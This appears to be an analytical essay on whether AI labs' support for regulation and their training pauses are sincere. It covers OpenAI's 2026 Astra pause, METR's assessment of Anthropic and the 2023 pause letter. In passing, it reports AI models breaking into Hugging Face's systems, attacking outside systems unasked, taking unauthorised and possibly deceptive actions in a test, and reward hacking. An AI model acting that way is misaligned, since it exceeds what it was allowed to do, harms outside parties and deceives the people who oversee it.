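OpenAI's record seems to weaken the claim that labs want rules that shut out rivals. *Reverse Regulatory Capture*, a post on the forum LessWrong, recounts that in 2022, before Altman's testimony, the company lobbied the European Union to keep its GPT models out of the AI Act's "high risk" class, which carries the strictest duties. In 2024 it opposed SB 1047, a California bill that would have imposed safety requirements on the most expensive models. Google and Meta also lobbied heavily against the bill, according to The Signal (2024), and the governor vetoed it. In May 2025 Altman told another Senate committee that requiring government approval before the release of powerful models would be "disastrous".

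If OpenAI had wanted licences as a moat, it should have wanted them more in 2025 than in 2023, because it had far more revenue to protect. Perhaps Altman changed his mind about the policy, or about what Washington would accept. Either way, OpenAI stopped asking for the rule that critics cite as its moat and worked to avoid others. Greg Brockman, an OpenAI co-founder, also backed a political fund alongside Andreessen Horowitz. *Big AI’s Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) describes the fund as promoting "industry-friendly policies" with tens of millions of dollars. It would be odd for Andreessen's firm and one of his supposed bootleggers to pay for the same campaign if they wanted opposite laws.

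The claim is harder to rule out for Anthropic, because it has supported several rules that other companies resisted. It asked for changes to SB 1047 and then told the governor that the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. In 2025 it endorsed California's SB 53, which requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents, and it opposed a ten-year federal ban on state AI laws. In February 2026 it gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that campaigns for AI safeguards.

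Anthropic was already publishing its own safety framework, so SB 53 cost it very little. A former congressional staffer interviewed for *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) said a company can gain from a rule like this by getting its existing practices written into law, avoiding new spending, and forcing its competitors up to the same level. That description fits SB 53 quite well, except that the competitors who would have to catch up include Meta and Google. They can easily pay for a few more documents, so any advantage Anthropic gets from the law must be small.

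The case that labs favour rules that suit them is stronger on trade with China than on licensing. In March 2025, two months after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a cheap and capable open-weight model, OpenAI urged the American government to consider banning Chinese-made models in some settings. Anthropic has long argued for tight controls on exports of advanced chips to China. Both policies would hold back competitors at almost no cost to the labs that propose them, much as an oil import quota did for American producers. There are also serious security arguments for both policies, and Anthropic's founders may well believe them.

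### What researchers have found

Wei and colleagues use "regulatory capture" for any policy that harms the public interest because of industry influence, whether it is too strict or too weak, which is a broader definition than most critics of AI labs use. In early 2024 they interviewed 17 experts from government, universities and civil society about how AI companies influence American policy. Most worried that companies would get weak rules or none, and only three mentioned companies using policy to affect competition.

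Two of those three doubted that labs were building regulatory moats. One reasoned that the labs had not yet turned their products into a successful business. That is no longer true, so the argument no longer helps the labs. The other thought barriers to entry were irrelevant when a single training run could cost a billion dollars, and this argument has held up better. The cost of computing power keeps out far more companies than a safety law would, since a $50 million compliance bill would add only 5% to the price of such a run.

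The study is small, and none of the experts worked for a company that develops general-purpose models, so none could describe such a company's strategy from the inside. Wei and colleagues note that many companies that support AI regulation in public are much less supportive in private. They also question the sincerity of some corporate accusations of regulatory capture, including those from Andreessen Horowitz.

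Later research also finds more resistance to rules than requests for them. Birhane and colleagues examined 100 news articles for signs of industry influence on AI regulation, and the most common justification they found was that regulation stifles innovation. Sorting articles this way takes a lot of judgement, and the two readers of each article chose exactly the same labels for only 21 of the 100 before discussing them. The study also counts what reporters covered, mostly around international summits between late 2023 and early 2025, so it can't show how often capture succeeds.

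Formal consultations offer less support for any version of the charge. In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) analysed 2,664 public comments on 40 American government proposals and requests for information about AI, looking for signs that businesses overwhelm officials with technical material. Comments from businesses contained less evidence than other comments of the same length. However, private meetings leave no such record, and in 13 of the 17 interviews by Wei and colleagues, interviewees named direct advocacy, which includes meetings and dinners, as a main channel of influence.

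### Whether start-ups and open models would pay

The moat argument assumes that small companies would have to comply, but most of the rules that labs have supported would spare them. SB 1047 applied to models that cost more than $100 million to build, and The Signal says no system then in existence had cost that much. SB 53 reserves its heaviest duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Under that threshold, the $200 million lab in the example above would avoid most of the $50 million bill. The large lab would still pay in full and gain no advantage over its smaller rival.

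Open-weight developers have no such general protection. A company as large as Meta would fall under these rules whether or not it published its weights, and some duties are harder to meet after publication. For example, a lab can't shut down copies of a model that other people have downloaded. The final version of SB 1047 therefore required a shutdown mechanism only for copies under the developer's control, but open-weight developers still worried about their liability for what other people might do with the rest.

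A rule could therefore hurt start-ups that it does not cover. Many of them build products on free models from larger companies. If the law made those companies more reluctant to release models, the start-ups would have to buy access from a lab such as OpenAI or Anthropic, which would gain customers as a result. This is the strongest part of Andreessen's and Ng's complaint, and a revenue exemption would not prevent this harm.

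Altman's 2023 proposal would have required a licence for models above a certain capability level. Training a model of any given capability gets cheaper each year, so a fixed threshold would eventually reach companies much smaller than the ones he said he had in mind.

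## The claim that a pause hides a plateau or a failed training run

If a pause hides a plateau or a failed training run, the lab gives up almost nothing by pausing, because the work was already in trouble. This differs from a pause meant to win publicity or a favourable law, where the lab gives up work it would have liked to finish.

Suppose, for example, that finishing a training run will cost another $500 million and the lab expects the model to bring in $2 billion. Abandoning the run would lose the lab $1.5 billion. If early results then disappoint and the lab cuts its forecast to $300 million, abandoning the run would save it $200 million, but outsiders who still believe the old forecast will credit it with giving up $1.5 billion. A pause therefore costs a lab least when its model has disappointed, which is also when the lab has the most reason to hide its results.

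A lab would lose little by stopping many of its training runs during a general plateau, in which each new model is barely better than the last, or during a shortage of chips or money. If it didn't have enough chips, it could stop training and use the ones it has to serve paying customers, and a lab short of money could put off an expensive run until it had raised more.

AI labs do abandon models and see their progress slow. OpenAI once dropped a model called Arrakis, according to The Information's *OpenAI Dropped Work on New ‘Arrakis’ AI Model in Rare Setback*. Later, *OpenAI Shifts Strategy as Rate of ‘GPT’ AI Improvements Slows* reported that the company was devising new techniques because its underlying models were improving more slowly. OpenAI did not call either setback a safety pause. A lab can usually drop a failed project without telling anyone, so it needs a cover story mainly when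 customers or investors are waiting for the model.

### What OpenAI stopped in August 2026

OpenAI's August pause is a good test of the claim that a pause hides a plateau or a failed training run, because the company described it in some detail and it came at a bad time for the business. OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face's systems in July. *突发！OpenAI下一代模型Astra项目生变* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet Zhidongxi (智东西), reports that on August 2 the company announced its next model, Astra, along with ten new results in mathematics and theoretical computer science from an internal version.

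Five days later, OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the "Critical" level for hacking in its Preparedness Framework, the safety rules it first published in 2023. A model reaches that level if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help. OpenAI stopped any internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules.

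OpenAI gave a fuller account on August 18 in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment while it secured its research systems, attacked them to look for weaknesses, and extended its monitoring. Shi (史, 2026), in Cailian's *OpenAI又宣布“暂缓前沿模型训练”？*, pointed out that the pause must have begun at least two weeks before the announcement, or by about August 4.

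OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold, pending more evidence from smaller runs that the models behaved as intended. A "significant number" of Astra training and testing jobs also stayed on hold and could restart once engineers had moved them to more secure systems.

OpenAI gave three reasons for the pause: the Hugging Face break-in, Astra's hacking ability and rapid progress in its internal research. Yang (杨, 2026), in *OpenAI持续暂停前沿模型训练*, a report for the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, writes that Altman denied a single event was decisive. Altman described a series of research findings that showed varying degrees of misalignment, and said capabilities had risen faster than the company's researchers expected. Executives would not estimate how long the delay would last. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *OpenAI Halts AI Training on Advanced Model*, quotes Mia Glaese,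 who leads safety work at OpenAI, as saying the company was "very far from everything running back to normal".

### A bad quarter

On the day of the announcement, the *Wall Street Journal* reported figures that OpenAI had given its investors. According to SiliconANGLE's summary of that report, *OpenAI falls further behind Anthropic, with disappointing revenue growth and mounting losses* (2026), second-quarter revenue was $6.7 billion, up 18% from the first quarter, but the operating loss had grown from $9.3 billion to $12.3 billion. Anthropic had just reported revenue of $11.6 billion and a small operating profit. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Reportedly Just Gave Investors Bad News on Eventual Profitability* discussed the figures alongside the announcement and remarked that OpenAI's progress toward profitability might be slowing down along with its models.

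The online commenters Liu quoted, who thought safety might become the standard excuse for poor training runs, also mentioned that several managers had recently left OpenAI. But the departures SiliconANGLE lists include a chief revenue officer and a former chief operating officer, and disappointing sales explain those better than a bad training run does. Other commenters made a stronger complaint when they asked what evidence users could see, besides OpenAI's own judgement, that it had finished its security work.

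Michael Dalton of OpenAI's technical staff told a security conference earlier in August, before either of the company's posts, that it was "consciously slowing down research to enhance security", according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). This makes the timing less suspicious, because it means OpenAI did not invent the slowdown on August 18 to distract from the newspaper story. However, its executives would have known the June quarter's results long before any newspaper did.

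A shortage of money is an unlikely explanation. OpenAI held more than $73 billion in cash and securities in the first quarter, according to gentic.news, and burned $3.7 billion of cash. Even if it had then burned cash at the rate of its second-quarter operating loss, the reserve would have lasted about six quarters. Pausing one stage of training for two weeks would not have saved much, since a lab that rents computing power on long contracts pays for most of it whether or not it trains anything.

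A chip shortage is a more plausible hidden reason for the pause, but OpenAI's reported safety measures count against it. OpenAI had told investors that growth picked up after it launched new models in July, and more customers need more computing power. But its new monitoring system uses about 20% as much computing power as the model activity it watches, and Yang reports that the company was also moving a large amount of computing power to safety research. A lab desperate for chips would be unlikely to take these measures, though the only evidence that OpenAI took them is its own word.

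Investors could also have had reason to punish a lab for a plateau. Two months before the pause, the technology writer Ed Zitron, a fierce critic of the industry, argued in *AI Is Slowing Down* (2026) that AI needs at least $3 trillion in revenue by the end of 2030 to survive. If he is even roughly right, a lab whose models had stopped improving would badly want to hide it. But announcing a slowdown is a strange way to reassure investors who are paying for fast progress. OpenAI had no need to mention its largest planned run, because customers were not expecting it by any particular date.

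Shi reports a rumour from the day before the announcement that OpenAI might launch Astra that week. After the announcement, traders on the betting site Polymarket put the chance of an August launch at 13%. If OpenAI needed an excuse for anything that month, it was for Astra's delay.

### The open-weight model of July 2025

A year earlier, OpenAI had given a safety reason for delaying an expected open-weight model. On July 11, 2025, about a week before the planned release, Altman said the company needed time for more safety tests and a review of "high-risk areas". He pointed out that nobody can recall a model's weights after publishing them. Aidan Clark, a research leader at OpenAI, called the model "phenomenal", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI delays release of open-weight model indefinitely over safety concerns* (2025).

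Many people preferred other explanations. The Chinese start-up Moonshot AI had released a strong open-weight model, Kimi K2, on the same day. In a thread on the forum Hacker News, *OpenAI delays launch of open-weight model* (martinald, 2025), several commenters guessed that OpenAI's model had turned out worse than a competitor's, though they disagreed about whether the competitor was Kimi K2 or Grok 4, from Elon Musk's company xAI. One wrote that no serious engineer would give safety as the reason, because users can strip the safety training out of any model they download. Gizmodo also quoted a post by Yuchen Jin, who had heard that the cause was not Kimi K2 but "a big issue" that OpenAI had found just before release.

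OpenAI released the model in two sizes on August 5, along with the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). One of the safety tests it describes answers the engineer's objection. OpenAI had retrained the larger model to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking, as a malicious user might, and concluded that it still fell short of the company's "High" risk level. The fact that users can remove safety training is a reason to run this kind of test before publishing the weights.

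Jin's rumour is unconfirmed but harder to dismiss. He was right that the model was much smaller than Kimi K2, which suggests he had a decent source, although many people expected a small model. Gizmodo had suggested that a fault serious enough to require retraining could push the release towards the autumn, so a delay of less than four weeks points to a less serious problem. The "big issue" might have been a safety problem, in which case Jin and Altman were describing the same thing.

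OpenAI had already delayed this model once, in June. Tech.co's *OpenAI Delays Open-Weight AI Model for ‘Something Amazing’* reports that Altman's reason then was that the research team had done "something unexpected and quite amazing". OpenAI evidently doesn't cite safety for every delay, but it gave a flattering reason both times, and outsiders couldn't check either one when Altman gave it.

### Telling a plateau from a precaution

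The mathematical results that OpenAI announced on August 2, 2026, came from a version of Astra from before the pause in reinforcement learning, or from around its start at the latest. They are better evidence than benchmark scores because mathematicians can check a proof without trusting the company that published it. A stalled model would be unlikely to produce ten such proofs.

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 16 days after announcing the pause, and its president, Greg Brockman, called it a "generational leap" (Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026)). OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems. According to Android Authority's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (2026), Astra was also OpenAI's first model to reach the Critical level for hacking, a possibility the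 company had said in August it could not rule out.

OpenAI chose which scores to publish. TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the ‘AGI Era’ Has Arrived* reported that GDPval, one of the company's own benchmarks, was missing from the launch. A lab can hide a disappointing result this way, but the omission cannot explain how a stalled model scored so well on the other benchmarks. The claim that OpenAI paused because Astra had hit a plateau is very probably wrong.

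A pause could still hide a less serious training problem. Reinforcement learning runs sometimes become unstable or develop faults, and engineers might need about two weeks to repair one. An excellent model in September would be consistent with either a repaired run or one that stopped for security work.

Astra's quality is also weak evidence about the largest run, because Altman had said the slowdown would affect later releases. OpenAI described that run as "planned", and the introduction to Sources' interview, *Sam Altman on OpenAI’s next model and the AI backlash*, calls it "delayed", so it had probably not started. If so, it can't have failed, although smaller experiments might have persuaded OpenAI that it would.

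Outsiders have confirmed much of the danger that OpenAI cited. Hugging Face was the victim of the break-in, and METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier AI models, investigated how the models had behaved. Liu reports that in early August the UK's AI Security Institute also found that recent models from OpenAI and Anthropic had taken unauthorised, possibly deceptive actions online during a routine test. If the pause hides a plateau or a failed training run, then OpenAI used a real danger to excuse an unrelated failure. That is possible, but it would mean the danger happened to emerge just when the company needed an excuse.

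Capability tests are more useful for judging whether a model's training had stalled. OpenAI said on August 7 that it would let government agencies and selected safety organisations test Astra. Testing the paused version would be especially valuable, because a test of the finished model cannot show what state it was in when training was paused.

The staff accounts from August agree. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, told reporters that he expected capabilities to improve much faster than before, which is the opposite of a plateau. But he and Glaese were speaking for the company, so their agreement adds little. Dalton's remark is slightly stronger evidence, since he was addressing security specialists before the company had published its explanation. A White House official also told Axios that OpenAI had informed the administration of its plan to delay Astra's release. Lying to the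 government about the reason would have been riskier than lying in a blog post, but the official did not say that anyone had checked the stated reason.

A failed training run would be hard to keep secret for years, because dozens or hundreds of people work on a large run and some of them later join competitors. Journalists learned about Arrakis and the earlier slowdown without an announcement. Former employees would also be more convincing witnesses than executives, but people deciding whether to believe a pause in the week it happens cannot wait years for that evidence.

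### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The most detailed outside evidence about progress inside a lab concerns Anthropic. Between August 12 and October 29, 2026, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff studied whether AI was speeding up the company's research. They interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, staffing and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Anthropic did not pay them but let them use its models for free.

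METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. In the main measurement, the models' scores on an index combining many benchmarks had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and the figure fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers.

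These figures are uncertain, but none is compatible with a plateau, which would put them near zero. A figure of 1 would mean that progress had continued at its old pace, which was already fast. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR also saw no strong diminishing returns that would stop progress from accelerating further. The main gap in the evidence is that it mostly concerns tasks with clear answers, as Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. A model could keep improving at those tasks while getting no better at the messier work that many customers pay for.

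Readers cannot check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". A cynic could reply that news of a failure also helps competitors, because it saves them from making the same mistake. METR's main protection was its right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether METR's findings depended on that material. It could also freely state its highest-level conclusions about risk. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement of evidence that METR found open to several interpretations, but they do not have to take Anthropic's word for the conclusion.

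Anthropic's public account of its research speed fits especially badly with the idea that it was hiding a plateau. In August, its public risk report said that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports that Anthropic conceded in the private version that the true figure might exceed two, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the company's July models had already crossed its early warning threshold. A lab hiding a plateau would want to exaggerate its speed, but Anthropic's public report erred toward understating it. Anthropic may have had a different motive for that, since crossing a safety threshold is inconvenient.

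METR published its assessment 25 days before Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay pre-training its next model, so a plateau is a poor explanation for that delay too. The assessment does not rule out late delivery of chips or data, which could delay pre-training even at a lab that was otherwise doing very well. It also covers only Anthropic, so it does not establish what happened inside OpenAI in August.

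### Why general progress does not rule out one failed run

An index of a lab's best models leaves out its failures. Suppose a lab carries out 20 large training runs in a year. Two fail, and the lab describes stopping one of them as a safety pause. It also pauses one healthy run because of a real danger. One of its two safety pauses therefore hid a failed run, even though 90% of its runs were healthy and its published models improved as fast as ever. Evidence of rapid progress makes a failed run less likely, but the runs a lab chooses to stop are not a random sample of all its runs.

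Rapid progress may produce more failed runs, because a lab moving fast will try larger and stranger ones. To find out whether a particular run was going well, an outsider would need to see records from before the halt of how the model's scores were changing, what faults the engineers had logged, and whether they had already discussed stopping. An evaluator with long-term access to the lab could examine these records without publishing them.

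Even those records might not show whether a run was stopped because it was failing or because it was dangerous, particularly in reinforcement learning. OpenAI's August post lists reward hacking, or cheating to earn rewards, among the misaligned behaviours that become more dangerous as models gain skills such as computer hacking. Reward hacking is also an ordinary way for a training run to fail, since the model's scores go up while its usefulness does not. If OpenAI stopped a run because of reward hacking, Altman could truthfully say that the company had stopped it for safety, even if an engineer truthfully said that the run had gone badly.

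## How the 2023 open letter for a six-month pause was read

In 2023, three years before OpenAI and Anthropic stopped any training, thousands of people signed a letter asking them to. They met much the same suspicion that the labs meet now. People disputed the signatories' motives and whether the technology deserved such alarm. No lab stopped, so nobody could argue about whether a training run had secretly failed.

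The Future of Life Institute is a nonprofit founded in 2014 that works on extreme risks from technology. Its open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), called on all AI labs to immediately stop training systems "more powerful than GPT-4" for at least six months. OpenAI had released GPT-4 two weeks earlier. The pause was to be public and verifiable and to include "all key actors". If the labs could not arrange it quickly, the letter called on governments to "step in and institute a moratorium".

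During the pause, labs and independent experts would write shared safety rules, which outside experts would audit. The signatories also asked for new regulators, tracking of large pools of computing power, watermarks on synthetic media, and liability for harm caused by AI. Most AI research and the sale of existing products could continue.

Fortune (2023) reported more than 1,100 signatories on March 29, the day after the letter appeared, and the Institute counted 27,565 by May 5. Some early names were false, including Xi Jinping and Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, both mentioned in PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development*. The Institute said that the letter had leaked before its planned publication and that people had added names maliciously.

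The real signatories included Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, two of the best-known academics in AI, the economist Daron Acemoglu, and Häggström, the mathematician who now thinks Amodei should stop AI development. Elon Musk also signed, as did the heads of two smaller AI companies, Emad Mostaque of Stability AI and Connor Leahy of Conjecture, and three researchers at Google's DeepMind. The leaders of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic did not sign.

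### Competitors who might have wanted time

One reading of the letter is that its signatories, or the influential ones, wanted to hold OpenAI back while they improved their own models. The computer scientist Diomidis Spinellis made this charge within days in *The hypocritical call to pause giant AI*. He pointed out that GPT-4 was thought to be the most powerful model, so a limit at its level would mainly restrict OpenAI, while other companies, many of which employed signatories, could keep improving their models.

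He was right about how the limit would work. If OpenAI made no progress during the six months, a lab ten months behind GPT-4 could keep training and finish four months behind. A lab two months behind would reach the limit after two months and have to stop too. A lab could therefore gain at most six months, or its distance behind GPT-4 if that is shorter, so the labs furthest behind would gain most.

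Musk's AI company was only 19 days old when the letter appeared, so it was far behind its competitors. eNCA's *Elon Musk forms X.AI artificial intelligence company* reported in April 2023, from a state business filing, that he had founded it on March 9. He did not announce the company, now known as xAI, until July 12. OpenAI (2025) emphasized this timing when it countersued Musk, who had first sued it in 2024 over an alleged founding agreement. OpenAI alleged that he had used the months of silence to recruit researchers, and that the moratorium would have stalled OpenAI "while all others, most notably Musk, caught up".

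OpenAI was defending itself against a competitor, so its account of Elon Musk's motives deserves some caution. But the dates are damaging even without that account. Musk, one of the letter's most famous signatories, was starting an AI lab in March 2023, and people reading the letter then would have wanted to know that.

The matter came up again when Musk's case against OpenAI went to trial in 2026. Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026) reports that OpenAI's lawyer, William Savitt, implied that Musk worried more about safety whenever someone else was in control. Fortune's *Elon Musk gets testy on the stand* (2026) reports that the judge told Musk's lawyers that their client was creating a company "in the exact same space" despite the risks he described. According to *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman's battle*, Musk was asked why he had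 not disclosed xAI when he signed the letter, and he replied that it was "just an open, non-binding letter" with hundreds of other signatories.

This is a poor excuse for the silence, but it counts slightly against the catch-up reading. If Musk thought the letter would bind nobody, he can't have expected it to give him much time to catch up. He had also been warning publicly about AI since at least 2014, long before he had a rival to ChatGPT. He may have sincerely feared AI and also liked the idea of OpenAI pausing.

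It is unclear how much a pause would have helped Elon Musk. His company xAI announced its first model, Grok, in November 2023, after a six-month pause would have ended, and ranked it below GPT-4. OpenAI could have used the six months for research and improving its existing products. Sam Altman said in April 2023 that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not be for some time, so the pause might have delayed its next model by much less than six months.

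In reply to a question about other countries, the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) says that six months is "not long enough for others to 'catch-up'". The point also applies to companies, but it is only a partial answer, since a competitor can benefit from closing half the gap.

The catch-up reading is a poor explanation of the letter as a whole. More than half of the roughly 110 prominent signatories listed by the Institute worked at universities. Perhaps half a dozen led or worked for a company that might have trained a rival to GPT-4. The Institute also claimed that more than 1,800 chief executives had signed, but very few chief executives run an AI lab. Some of the prominent signatories also had conflicting commercial interests. Craig Peters, the head of Getty Images, signed alongside Mostaque, whose company Getty was suing at the time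 for using its pictures.

The leaders of Google and Anthropic did not sign the letter. Both companies were far better placed than Musk to overtake OpenAI, so if they had cared only about catching up, they should have welcomed it. Perhaps they expected to reach the letter's GPT-4 limit soon themselves and so had less to gain.

A different suspicion concerns the Institute's funding. According to PC Gamer, the Musk Foundation gave it about €3.5 million in 2021, making the foundation its largest listed donor. The Institute said that its staff wrote the letter in consultation with Bengio, Russell and the heads of several nonprofits, and that the other signatories first heard of it when asked to sign. If so, Musk did not draft the letter, but the Institute's staff could still have been influenced by what they thought a large donor would like.

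### Why people signed

For *Why They're Worried*, the MIT students Struckman and Kupiec (2023) emailed 143 early signatories, received 37 contributions and spoke with 21 people, including retired academics, active researchers, law professors and chief executives. Almost none had much hope of a six-month pause when they signed. Alessandro Perilli, a technology executive, said he didn't believe that anybody who signed expected one.

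People who didn't expect a pause couldn't have been planning to catch up during it. Most of them wanted attention from the public and regulators, and some also hoped to help the labs. Peter Reiner, a professor at the University of British Columbia, thought the letter gave companies "some cover" for being cautious when competition pushed them to hurry. The Institute similarly said it believed the labs' leaders would themselves like a pause but felt unable to stop alone.

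Some people signed the letter without fully agreeing with it. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, signed although he "disagreed with almost every line". A large majority of the contributors did not foresee the apocalyptic outcomes that parts of the letter describe.

The study was coursework with a small, self-selected sample, and anyone who had signed the letter to slow a competitor was unlikely to tell two students. It is decent evidence about the professors but almost none about Musk, whom it does not quote.

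### Criti-hype

Many of the letter's best-known critics focused more on what it claimed about AI than on who would gain from a pause. They objected to what Lee Vinsel, who studies technology and society at Virginia Tech, had called "criti-hype", meaning criticism of a technology that both depends on the hype about it and adds to it. *To Be, Or Not To Be?* (2024), a paper on regulating AI systems that can't do what their makers promise, credits him with coining the term in 2021. A critic who warns that chatbots will soon outwit humanity, for example, accepts the promoters' claims about the technology's power but presents that power as a danger.

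Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor called the letter hype in AI Snake Oil's *A misleading open letter about sci-fi AI dangers ignores the real risks*. They objected to its statement that AI systems were becoming "human-competitive at general tasks", for which the letter cited one paper by OpenAI and another by researchers at Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor. They argued that good marks in exams designed for people are weak evidence of usefulness in the real world. They also argued that the letter exaggerated what the models could do, which helped companies by portraying them as "creators of otherworldly tools".

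The charge of criti-hype concerns a warning's content and effects, so it can be true of someone who is entirely sincere, as most of the professors who signed the letter probably were. Dismissing a lab's warning as hype also attributes a commercial motive to the lab. People easily confuse the two charges. Vice's *Big Tech Wants You to Think AI Will Kill Us All*, a page introducing a podcast with Vinsel, says that people tell you these technologies could ruin us all "when they're selling something", but few of the letter's signatories were selling anything.

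The charge that the letter helped OpenAI is also hard to reconcile with the reading that it was meant to help competitors catch up. OpenAI did not see the letter as helpful, since it later described it in court as part of a competitor's campaign against the company. A letter could both flatter a company and delay it, but the two critics would then need to say which effect was larger.

The Institute replied that many leading AI scientists thought AI could become as capable as the best humans, and that building such AI was the stated goal of several labs. It conceded that "we, and many others" might be wrong. Events have since supported the Institute's view of where the technology was heading. Narayanan and Kapoor called losing control of AI a science-fiction worry, but three years later OpenAI's agents attacked outside systems that nobody had asked them to attack.

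The critics had a stronger case about the models of 2023, and one lab leader now broadly agrees with them on that point. Amodei wrote in September 2026 that pausing had "made little sense" in 2023, because the models could not act coherently in the world and were not capable of significant deception or cyberattacks. He thought trying to learn about alignment from them was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He had always asked what anyone would do with the extra time from a pause. He now thinks they could use it to study current models, which do misbehave in revealing ways.

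The letter called for shared safety rules and better institutions, some of which would have been useful whatever the models could do. But the Institute admitted that the institutions would take longer than six months to build. The letter's threshold for the pause was also vague. In Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethics researcher at Hugging Face, said it was unclear what counted as more powerful than GPT-4. The Institute suggested measuring this by the amount of computing used in a training run.

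Amodei's judgement is convenient for him, since it explains why he wants to slow down now and did not in 2023. But the catch-up reading predicts that he would have supported a pause then, because Anthropic was behind OpenAI and would probably have gained from a freeze at GPT-4's level.

### Attention to present harms

Mitchell had also written, with three colleagues, a well-known 2021 paper on the dangers of large language models, which the letter cited in its first footnote. Three days after the letter appeared, the four rejected it in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* (Gebru, Bender and colleagues, 2023). They objected to "fearmongering and AI hype" and argued that the focus on imagined "powerful digital minds" drew attention from harms already under way: worker exploitation, data theft, the spread of synthetic media, and the concentration of power in a few hands.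 Instead of a pause, they wanted laws that would require companies to disclose their training data and the design of their models, and would hold builders responsible for their products' outputs.

Narayanan and Kapoor made the same complaint with examples. They thought careless use of AI was a bigger problem than the flood of machine-made propaganda the letter asked about. The news site CNET, for example, had drafted 77 financial articles with an automated tool and later found errors in 41. The letter also asked about automating all jobs, but a pause on new models would not have helped the workers who earned less than $2 an hour filtering toxic text out of ChatGPT.

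Some of this criticism did concern motives. Gebru and colleagues wrote that academics enjoying the AI boom were "largely financially beholden to Silicon Valley". Mitchell told Reuters that the letter's narrative benefited the Institute's supporters. According to Techdirt, Narayanan tweeted that long-term worries had been "repeatedly strategically deployed to divert attention from present harms", though he called the worries valid.

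The remark about academics does not fit well with their signing the letter, since a professor who depended on money from the leading AI companies would be taking a risk by asking them to pause. Narayanan's charge is more plausible for companies facing awkward questions about copyright or pay than for the people who signed this letter.

Gebru and colleagues overstated when they wrote that the letter addressed none of the ongoing harms. Its demands for watermarks and liability bear on present harms, and Gebru and colleagues welcomed the watermarks. They were right that the letter offered nothing to underpaid workers or to artists whose pictures had gone into training data. The Institute answered that concern about present and future harms was "not mutually exclusive" and pointed to its support for the European Union's AI Act.

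There is little evidence either way on whether the letter diverted attention from current problems. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) notes that criticism of the focus on existential risk gets plenty of media coverage but much less academic scrutiny. Struckman and Kupiec offer a small piece of evidence that the letter did not divert attention. Many of their interviewees cared mostly about current problems such as misinformation and fraud, and had used the letter to draw attention to them.

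### What a signature cost

Signing the letter could not settle the question of motive, because it required almost no sacrifice. A professor with no lab had no training run to stop. Musk, Mostaque and Leahy did have companies, but the letter's limit was above anything those companies could build at the time, so they could have complied fully and kept working as before. The DeepMind researchers risked a little more, since they were asking their own employer to stop. Nearly everyone else risked only some mockery from colleagues, and that risk was the same for sincere and cynical signatories.

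Musk could have shown more good faith by announcing his company when he signed and promising to train no models of any capability for six months. He would have lost recruits and time, and his support for the pause would have been hard to explain as a plan to catch up.

A lab that stops its own training is in the opposite position from most of the signatories, because its competitors gain the time it gives up. The catch-up reading could therefore explain why a trailing lab might call for everyone to pause, but not why a leading lab would pause alone. The other two complaints would apply even if stopping cost the lab billions of dollars, because it could still be wrong about how dangerous its model was, and the workers who filter its data would be no better paid.

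## Why a real halt can say more than a warning

Signing the 2023 letter required so little sacrifice that people could do it whatever their motives, and warnings from lab leaders have the same weakness. Since the 1970s, economists and political scientists have studied how a listener can learn from someone who has a reason to mislead. Their work explains when a halt is more convincing than a warning, and why even an expensive halt can be insincere.

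### What a free warning can convey

Cheap talk can be informative. In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) modelled an informed speaker and a listener who has to act on what the speaker says. They found that the speaker can in effect convey only the range in which the truth lies, and that the listener learns more when their interests are closer.

Suppose a model's danger could be anything from 0 to 100, with every value equally likely. A regulator wants rules exactly as strict as the danger warrants. The lab wants them 10 points stricter, perhaps because strict rules would hurt its rivals. If the regulator believed the lab's number, a lab whose model rated 30 would report 40. The regulator would start subtracting 10, the lab would add more, and soon the regulator could learn nothing from exact numbers.

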